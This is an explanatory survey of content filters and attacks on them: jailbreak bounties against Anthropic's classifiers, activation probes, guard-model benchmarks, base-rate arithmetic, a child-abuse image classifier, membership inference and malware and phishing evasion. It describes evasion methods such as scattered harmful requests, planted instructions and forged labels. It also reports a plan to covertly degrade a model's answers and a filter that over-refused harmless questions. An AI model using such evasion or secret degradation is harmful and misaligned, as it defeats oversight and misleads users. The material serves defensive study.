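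Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, after which four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest favoured attackers in some ways, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers as attacks came in. Even so, the universal jailbreak came within a week, whereas earlier testers had found none in 3,000 hours against a filter that refused 44% of all queries. Results against such a filter don't carry over to one that people could use.

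Some failures were not caused by classification errors. During the prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Constantin (2026) reported a larger gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*: the company's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

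### Judging the reply together with its prompt

Further attacks revealed a weakness in this design's practice of checking prompts and replies separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to word its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Such disguises usually make the model's answers worse, to varying degrees.

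*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply as it appears, always together with the prompt. The researchers compared it with a rebuilt version of the older pair in a new round of paid attacks using eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four attacks on the older pair worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

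The exchange classifier failed less than half as often per query, but with counts this small, luck could explain the gap. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, though the researchers don't expect that difference to matter much.

The counts may also be unreliable because a language model graded the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges become unreliable when an attack distorts the text or when the replies come from a different model than the one on which researchers validated the judge, and both could apply here. The case for the exchange classifier depends at least as much on how it works, since a reply that makes sense only alongside its prompt is easier to judge with the prompt at hand.

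The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the large one. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag only triggers a second look. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. Together with more efficient models and software, the change reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

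This two-stage version had 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries, the same rate as the exchange classifier, and no attack in the bounty programme got full answers to all eight questions. However, a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. So even if a crowd of paid attackers finds no universal jailbreak in half a million queries, a determined expert might still find one.

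### Probes on the model's own activations

The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the cost, because it read everything. The researchers replaced it with something that needs hardly any computing of its own. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The model needs them to choose the next word and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its features:

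p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, taken from all layers and joined end to end. W is a list of learned weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. Wᵀψₜ + b is therefore the same kind of weighted sum as in the old spam filters, with activations in place of words. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum into a probability.

Training the probe raises a difficulty that spam filters don't have. People and models label whole conversations, but the probe must give a verdict at every token, and a conversation that ends badly may begin with a perfectly innocent question. If the probe had to call every token in it harmful, it would learn to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the sum over 16 consecutive tokens, written z̄ₜ, and weight each position's error during training by

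wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s in the conversation, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that look harmless count for almost nothing, so the innocent opening does no damage. In a harmless conversation the weight falls on the most confident false alarm, which is the right place for it, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the reply. The averaging keeps a single odd token from setting off the filter.

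Researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger exchange classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks, two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with either.

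Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because manipulating a model's activations is much harder than manipulating its output. The recorded conversations don't test this, because nobody in them was attacking a probe. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

Better evidence comes from a new round of live attacks on the complete system, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours. The table compares the system with its earlier versions, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

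| System | Serious failures | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, older pair = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in cost is clear. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because one more failure would have put the final system behind the two-stage version. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in about 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older pair. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that judging prompt and reply together helps, but very little evidence about which of the newer versions is safest. The last round found no universal jailbreak, but that does not rule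 out the kind of success outside experts had against the two-stage version.

Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the first system had a different constitution and different thresholds. The rebuilt older pair in the table refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it, and it counts every flagged query, whether or not the flag was correct. The figure applies only to that list of forbidden content. Stricter filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, drew complaints, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%.

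### Guard models and language models as judges

Most companies can't build such a system, but they can download a guard model, a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. Companies can also instruct a general-purpose language model to judge whether content is harmful. Several groups compared the two approaches in 2026, and their results depended heavily on what they tested.

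In the *Safety-Flag* experiment, Hu ran four open guards on most of the same items as the six general models. The general models flagged 33% of harmless items on average, ranging from about 10% for OLMo-2-7B to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four guards flagged fewer than that average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. The comparison also used weak general models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Two hosted OpenAI models that Hu ran for reference, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, flagged only 6% and 10% of harmless items and missed 25% and 19% of harmful ones.

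A guard model's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test used. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Hu's test, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a smaller version blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries and flagged only 1.3% of harmless ones. A small Llama Guard model blocked as many harmful queries but flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones.

False positive rates vary widely with the choice of harmless items. On everyday material such as maths and programming tasks, the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured a rate of 0.23% for ShieldGemma on prompts, and 0.26% for a probe similar to Anthropic's, built into an open model. On harmless material from safety benchmarks, the rates are tens of times higher. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, compared guard models on 72,229 items in six languages. Two versions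 of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless items. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points lower than that of the paper's own larger guard, which flagged 9.8%.

The same paper includes a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5% of them, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6%. The developers of two of the guards ran this comparison, so their own guards' good results are less convincing, but the spread among the others is hard to dismiss. A company that picks a guard by its published accuracy could end up with one that blocks nine out of ten legitimate questions on a sensitive subject.

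The model a guard is built on seems to matter as much as its specialised training. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, replies and the reasoning that some models write before replying. Guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally caught more unsafe content than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Size also helps. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, two of the three best moderators were general-purpose models with no safety fine-tuning. The top scorer, MiMo-V2.5, has 311 billion parameters and scored 91.9 out of 100, while the best fine-tuned guard has 7 billion and scored 86.0. Much of the guard's score came from not flagging harmless content and from giving consistent answers. On catching harm alone it scored 67.1, against 87.2 for a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters.

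Large models are slow, which is a problem for a filter that has to run before every reply. In October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues (*Same Attack, Different Judge*) tested five language models from the GPT and GLM families as judges, and each took between 4 and 24 seconds per decision. Jev, a commercial model of the probability-only kind that Basciano and colleagues tried on malware, took 0.7 seconds. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all six models caught between 79% and 89% of the harmful ones, but Jev wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones, compared with 9% to 17% for the slower judges.

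Li and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 on two tasks somewhat outside its training. It caught 30% of hidden instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads, while the other six each caught at least 95%. It caught 52% of phishing emails, while the other six caught between 61% and 81%.

The researchers then attacked all the systems in the same ways. Adding one sentence that gave an email an innocent explanation made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before. The same attack got past the language-model judges at most 28% of the time and never got past Jev. A different sentence, added to harmful requests, reversed more than half of the two GPT judges' blocks and 9% of Jev's. Some of these reversals may have been correct, because the sentence also narrowed the request. The researchers did not check what a chatbot would have answered. On phishing emails, Jev was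 more vulnerable to forged labels claiming that an email had already passed a check, which got up to 29% of phishing past it.

With 100 cases per test, small differences between systems in this study mean little, especially since some of the judges are inconsistent. When Li and colleagues sent the same unaltered input again, the GPT and GLM judges changed their verdict in 4% to 8.6% of cases, Jev did so in at most 1%, and Llama Guard 3 never did. Users can therefore sometimes get a blocked request past a language-model judge by sending it again, whether the request is harmless or harmful.

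## Rare bad inputs and the cost of false alarms

Many of the test sets described so far were half bad and half harmless, but bad inputs are much rarer in real traffic. Very few uploaded pictures show child abuse, and very few questions to a chatbot come from somebody building a weapon. A filter that does well on a balanced test can overwhelm its owner with false alarms on real traffic.

If a platform receives 10 million items a day and 1 in 10,000 is bad, it receives 1,000 bad items and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter that detects 95% of the bad items at a false positive rate of 1% would flag 950 bad items and about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) would be just under 1%. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take about 840 hours, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

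Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter labels correctly, hides this problem. The filter above is 99% accurate, but a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, because it is wrong only about the 1,000 bad items. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01% and detection stayed at 95%, the filter would make about 1,050 mistakes a day (50 misses and 1,000 false alarms), so it would still be slightly less accurate than having no filter. Most platforms would still want it, since it would find 950 of the 1,000 bad items and about half of its flags would be right. Accuracy ranks the two options wrongly because it counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

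The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of items that are bad, d is the share of bad items that the filter detects, and f is the false positive rate. When bad items are rare, half of the flags are right if f is about equal to π × d. So the false positive rate has to be roughly as small as the share of bad items before a flag is even as reliable as a coin toss. For nine flags in ten to be right on this platform, it would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

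Precision depends on how common malware is in the traffic as well as on the model. EMBER2024's baseline caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half malware. At the same threshold, its precision would be under 1% if 1 file in 10,000 were malicious.

### What a lower false positive rate costs

Detection would usually fall below 95%, because the platform can lower a given model's false positive rate only by raising the decision threshold. The distribution of the model's scores determines how many more bad items get through.

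The table shows this for a simple case. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and on 4 for bad items. These curves give the example filter its 95% detection at a 1% false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Bad items caught, of 1,000 | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 953 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
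| 0.1% | 3.09 | 819 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 611 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 396 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 226 | 10 | 96% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the filter catches 611 bad items instead of 950, and 38% of its flags are correct instead of about half. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves. The harmless items with the highest scores tend to be unusual, such as a security company's testing tools or a doctor's photographs, and if there are many of them, detection falls faster than in the table.

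Adding a second check is often better than raising the threshold. Only 1 in 10,000 items is bad to begin with, but after a first check with a 1% false positive rate, nearly 1 in 100 flagged items is bad. If a second check also detects 95% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 900 bad items and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged. The platform gets nearly the precision of a 0.01% false positive rate and still catches 90% of the bad items. Antivirus products and chatbot filters work in stages mainly to save time and computing power, but doing so can also improve precision. A second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first, and different models often flag the same unusual files.

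### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A detector can always catch more by flagging more, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate and compare how much each detector catches at that rate. They score a large set of harmless items, set a threshold that only, say, 1 in 1,000 of them exceed, and count the bad items above it.

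AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false positive rates because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. False positive rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to it, so a detector that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of 0.999.

How low the false positive rate must be depends largely on how many items the detector checks. Nebula, the behavioural model in OBELISK, classifies whole programs, and its developers tested it at a false positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000. QuasarNix, a detector from the same line of research, works at a rate of at most 1 in a million. It detects reverse shells on Linux, which are connections that an intruder makes a victim's computer open to the outside in order to send it commands. A single command to a legitimate program already on the computer can open one. There is then no malicious file to scan,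 and blocking the program would also stop administrators from doing their jobs.

The detector has to judge ordinary commands instead, and computers run many of them. In a company with 10,000 computers that each run 1,000 commands a day, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. A rate of 1 in a million would produce about ten, which a small security team could investigate.

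Real attacks are too scarce in such logs to train a model on. QuasarNix splits known attacks into templates and recombines the parts into many new, working commands. This produces plenty of training examples, but they are all based on known techniques, so the model's performance on a completely new technique is harder to predict.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. A test on 10,000 harmless items can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 1 in a million, because it will probably produce no false alarms in either case. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, a developer needs about 3 million harmless examples with no false alarms, and the examples have to resemble the harmless items the detector will meet in use. Academic test sets are rarely that large, which partly explains why many papers don't report results at false-alarm rates below 1% or 0.1%.

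### OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images

Classifiers that look for new images of child sexual abuse face both problems. Abusive images are rare among uploads, and possessing them is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers can't simply collect a test set. François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in April 2026 that companies selling these classifiers published almost nothing about their performance, and that organisations routinely give up on the tools because they can't evaluate them (*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*).

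On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released a new classifier with a model card describing its intended use, performance and limitations. The classifier scores each image to help reviewers decide what to look at first. OpenAI trained and tested it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse images. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases.

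The model card covers both offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of images with known labels, and online evaluation, which uses images from real traffic that people check after the classifier has scored them. On production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

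In an offline test, the developers know which images are abusive, so they can count the ones that the classifier misses. But the precision depends on how many harmless images they choose to include. In live use the mixture is real, so the precision is meaningful. However, reviewers normally see only flagged images, so nobody knows how many abusive ones went unflagged. The 72% measures the reviewers' workload, not the share of abuse that the classifier finds.

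The 72% precision is specific to OpenAI's own traffic and threshold. OpenAI gets 28 wrong flags for every 72 correct ones. If another website used the classifier with the same threshold, but abusive images were ten times rarer there, it would get about 7 correct flags for the same 28 wrong ones, a precision of around 20%. A site that adopts the classifier has to measure its own precision before it decides what a flag should trigger.

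OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the new one flagged 48% fewer images in early internal tests and found about the same number of abusive ones. If the 72% applies to the same images, then for every 1,000 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 520, and each would find about 374 abusive images. Wrong flags would fall from about 626 to 146, a drop of more than three quarters. Each wrong flag takes a reviewer's time and exposes someone's private picture to a stranger.

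The offline results showed a more troubling difference between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

An average over all groups would hide this gap, just as accuracy hides false alarms. OpenAI could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but it would also flag more harmless images. Better training data might help without adding false alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones. They still consider publication a step forward, and expect other providers' classifiers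 to have similar gaps that nobody can see.

This classifier's scores are meant to be used alongside human review. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations get access only if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A precision of 72% is good enough to choose which images a reviewer looks at, but far too low to accuse anyone automatically, because a wrong flag could lead to a police report about an innocent parent.

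### Claude Fable 5 and the price of a mistake

How high to set a threshold depends on the price of each mistake. Suppose a classifier gives an honest probability p that an item is bad. Flagging it is the better choice if the expected damage from letting it through, p × (cost of a miss), is greater than the expected damage from flagging it, (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). This gives

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

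Microsoft's default blocking threshold of 90%, which let Bad Rabbit run, makes sense if blocking a legitimate program does nine times as much damage as letting a malicious one through. If a miss instead does a thousand times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.1%, so the filter should flag even requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless.

Anthropic chose something closer to the second policy for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* traces the strictness to Claude Mythos, the model Fable 5 is based on. Anthropic had judged Mythos too good at hacking for public release. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking skills, so a missed attack could be very harmful.

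The day after the launch, the article's author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter treated the question as risky enough to trigger a downgrade. The same question soon got a normal answer. Nearly any sensible threshold would let it pass, so the low threshold was probably not the only fault, and the classifier must also have scored the question far too high.

The public outcry was instead about Anthropic's plan to subtly worsen Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, without telling the user. The plan was apparently meant to hinder rivals. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared it would get in the way of academics who test models or study AI in the public interest.

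Secrecy also makes false alarms worse. Users who see a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere, but they may believe a quietly degraded answer. A researcher testing Fable 5 could publish a score that partly measured the filter. The company also doesn't get reports of these false alarms, because users can't see them.

Anthropic backed down within about a day of the launch. It said it would openly pass requests for help with training advanced language models to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It also said it was working to reduce false positives, and it later sharply reduced how often it blocked biology questions.

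Passing a flagged request to an older model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. By the formula above, this justifies a lower threshold than Anthropic could use if it refused every flagged request. False alarms still hurt users who rely on the best model for legitimate work, and they probably affect security researchers and biologists more often than most. Disclosing the downgrade instead of hiding it also lets attackers know that the filter caught their request.

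### Room below the threshold

A strict limit on false alarms helps attackers even if they know nothing about it. In the bell-curve example, a typical bad item scores 4. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.33, so the attacker has to lower the score by 1.67 to get through. At 0.01%, the threshold is 3.72, so lowering the score by 0.28 is enough. At 0.001%, a typical bad item passes without any change.

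The same good-word attack on the same spam filter lowers detection more when the filter is set to a lower false positive rate. If every spammer adds one harmless-looking word that lowers a message's score by 0.9, as "meeting" did in the earlier example, detection falls from 95% to 78% at a 1% false positive rate and from 61% to 27% at a 0.01% rate. If they add two such words, it falls to 45% and 6%, respectively.

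Published robustness figures are hard to use unless the threshold is known. A detector that withstands an attack at a 1% false positive rate may be easy to evade at the lower rate its owner can tolerate. Attackers can also gain when a developer loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. This may partly explain why a universal jailbreak was found for the more permissive version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but not for the prototype.

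A platform can use a lower threshold for some uploads based on where they came from. Suppose that 1 in 100 uploads from accounts created that day is bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. For those uploads, a filter that detects 95% of bad items at a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 49%. Across the whole platform, reaching about the same precision would take a false positive rate of 0.01%, even if the filter still detected 95% of bad items. The platform can keep the threshold at 2.33 for new accounts and raise it for everyone else. An attacker with a new account then has to change an upload much more to get it through than they would at the higher threshold, which gives them a reason to steal or buy an old account instead.

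## What attackers want, what they know and where they can test

How hard a filter is to beat depends on who is trying to beat it. Buying an old account makes sense for a spammer who plans to post for weeks, but not for an intruder who needs one employee to open one file. Besides the attacker's aims and knowledge, a threat model for a filter has to cover what happens when the attacker tests something, including who else sees the test, which image research rarely has to consider.

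### What counts as success

An intruder needs only one item to get through, and can improve the odds by sending many. If a filter catches 95% of one kind of message and its mistakes on different messages are independent, 14 differently worded messages give the sender an even chance that at least one arrives, and 90 raise the chance to 99%. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a filter that detects a trick tends to catch most versions of it, so the sender needs more messages than this or a new trick.

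Other attackers need a whole campaign to survive for a few hours. Phishing websites, which imitate the login page of a bank or a shop to steal passwords, only have to collect enough passwords before blocklists list them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to visit 15.7 million phishing addresses reported over two years, and 61% didn't load. Defenders facing a campaign need a fast second verdict about as much as an accurate first one. Bad Rabbit, for example, had only 14 minutes before Defender began to block it.

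Some attackers want the filter to flag harmless items. A seller might want a rival's adverts blocked, or a spammer might hope that many false alarms will lead the owner to raise the threshold. One way to do this is to corrupt the training data, for instance by reporting legitimate mail as spam.

The remaining goal is information, either a copy of the model or facts about its training data. Filters are unusually sensitive targets for this because some are trained on data from people's worst moments.

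### Who was in the training data?

AI companies increasingly use classifiers to detect users in emotional distress, and these must be trained on examples that resemble real conversations about self-harm or despair. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could find out which conversations a company had used. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Against a distress classifier, such an attack can reveal that a company kept a particular person's conversation and labelled it as a sign of distress.

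The attack relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Confidence alone proves little, since any decent filter is confident about an obvious case. The attacker therefore compares the filter with a reference classifier that learned from similar but separate data:

membership score = log f(x) − log r(x)

Here f(x) is the probability the filter gives the text's true label, and r(x) is the probability the reference gives that label. If both give 0.99 to an obvious case, the score is 0. If the text is ambiguous, so the reference gives 0.5, but the filter gives 0.9, the score is about 0.59. The most likely explanation is that the filter memorised the label. Hughes and colleagues' new idea was to focus on ambiguous texts, which they identified with a third classifier.

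On the distress classifier, this attack identified 19% of the training conversations at a false positive rate of 5%. That is 3.5 times as many as the best earlier method, which found about 5% and was hardly better than guessing. How much an attacker can conclude about one person depends on what share of the attacker's texts were in the training set. If half were, 79% of the attack's positive results would be correct, but if only 1 in 100 were, about 4% would be.

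The experimental setup also helped the attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves on public datasets, and their attacker saw exact probabilities, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only whether the reply stops. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's output lowered the attack's AUROC by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. How a company expands a small set of training examples seems to matter more than adding noise. In a separate test, including each example four times in the training data raised the attack's AUROC by 0.14, while paraphrasing the examples lowered it by 0.08 to 0.10 and still improved the classifier.

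### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the filter ranges from everything to almost nothing, and researchers use the usual terms for it inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) read 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Some of the "white-box" attackers in these papers had the training data and others didn't, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another's white-box attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that researchers state what the attacker knows about each part of the system instead of using these labels.

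An attacker may know some parts of a filter but not others. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so if a company uses it unchanged, attackers can get its parameters. They may still not know the decision threshold, which blocklists run before the model, or when a person reviews the result.

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can train or obtain a substitute model that imitates the target, and test attacks on it. An attack prepared on the substitute and then used on the target is called a transfer attack. In *Breaking the Black Box* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues built imitation models of 11 commercial antivirus products. The models agreed with the products' verdicts on 97.43% of files and required about 67 queries per malicious file. Agreement fell by only 1.59% over seven months, so vendors' updates did little to make the imitations obsolete.

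High agreement overstates how useful an imitation is to an attacker. Half of the test files were harmless, mostly well-known commercial programs and parts of Windows, and any good detector passes those. An attacker cares about altered malware close to the line between malicious and harmless, where models that agree on nearly everything else can differ. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier imitation studies.

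The study included about 120,000 malicious files, so it would have needed roughly eight million queries per product. Someone who runs the scanner themselves can make that many, but someone who has to send each query through an account on another company's service almost certainly can't.

### Who sees each test

An attacker can buy an antivirus product, install it on a spare computer and scan as many files as they like. If the computer is offline, the vendor never learns about the tests, and a failed attempt wastes only time. But an offline scanner can't use the vendor's cloud models, so its results are incomplete. If the attacker goes online to get the full verdict, the product may upload a copy of the file, and the vendor could have the new malware before the attacker uses it on anyone.

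VirusTotal can seem more convenient because it returns many products' verdicts at once, but it also shares the files with security companies. A malware developer who uploads a new program therefore gives it to the people who write detection rules, even if no product detects it. Files that no product detects at first can also be detected later, as EMBER2024's challenge files were.

Online platforms judge the account as well as the content. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe the company's spam defences as four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour and stops the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks at its conduct, such as how fast it acts and whom it contacts. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack.

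A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer caught the post, so they may waste effort redrawing a picture when the problem was the account. Facebook's response also varies. It may remove the post, ban the account, demand proof that the user is human, or wait and see. One layer's result can make another layer stricter, so an account that looks slightly suspicious gets a lower limit on how often it may act. The same post can even get different responses on different tries, for reasons the spammer can't control.

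Some filters don't show attackers their verdicts directly. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages whose verdicts go to the security company's customers. To learn the verdict on a page, a phisher has to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appears on a blocklist, by which time the page is useless.

Chatbots give attackers more information, because users see at once whether they got an answer. But the company that runs the filter can also see every attempt. It can keep the prompts, link them to one account and close that account, so a flagged query harms an attacker much more here than in a test on their own computer.

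### AVCheck and the market for private tests

Some criminals pay for counter-antivirus services, which run a file through many antivirus products, as VirusTotal does, but don't pass it on to the products' makers. On May 27, 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, called one of the largest such services in the world.

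In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four web domains and their server. Besides AVCheck, these included sites for crypting, which uses software to disguise malware and make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could disguise a file with one service and check with another whether the disguise worked.

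An international operation took down crypting sites that criminals had used for more than a decade to test malware, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wants. The FBI said in court filings that people behind the Ryuk ransomware used one of the seized sites, and that the same site had come up in at least 37 other investigations.

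A market that lasts ten years is good evidence that malware developers test their files before release and will pay to hide those tests from defenders. It is weaker evidence about how they change the files between tests, because a customer can keep buying newly disguised versions of a file until one passes without knowing anything about the detection model.

The tests were also less private than customers had hoped. Investigators bought services undercover, and SecurityWeek reported that they seized AVCheck's database, which contained email addresses that linked its use to ransomware groups. In January 2026 Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) describes him as AVCheck's suspected operator, but Security.NL's *Nederlander aangehouden wegens scandienst voor malware-ontwikkelaars*, which follows the prosecutors'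 statement, describes a separate inquiry into a scanning service for malware developers, prompted by information from the AVCheck case.

### What phishers do to evade filters

AVCheck's customers could work by trial and error. Many academic attacks, such as Goodfellow's attack on images, instead use gradients, which measure how the model's score changes as each part of the input changes. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers hardly ever use gradients, and their best evidence comes from phishing.

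The detector that they studied uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise a company's logo on a page that the company doesn't own. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the classifiers. The most common tricks were these:

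| What the phishers did | Pages, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Some pages used more than one trick. A few pages disguised words such as "log in", and one asked for a "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to keep software from reading the text in an image, and none of them requires knowledge of the model.

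The sample can't show that phishers never use gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. The study is also biased towards their conclusion. The researchers judged screenshots by eye, and the small changes that gradient attacks make are often invisible. And they saw only pages that left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently pass a page.

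Ji and colleagues avoided the second problem by starting from reports of phishing, whether or not a particular detector had flagged the page. They ran popular research models on 451,000 phishing sites and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Again they mostly found simple changes, such as a recoloured logo, a missing login form or "facebook" in capital letters. Some phishers may not have been trying to fool a classifier, since a careless copy of a page can do so by accident. The models did about 20.7% worse on these sites than in their developers' own tests. One flagged 78% of the phishing sites and 93% of the legitimate ones.

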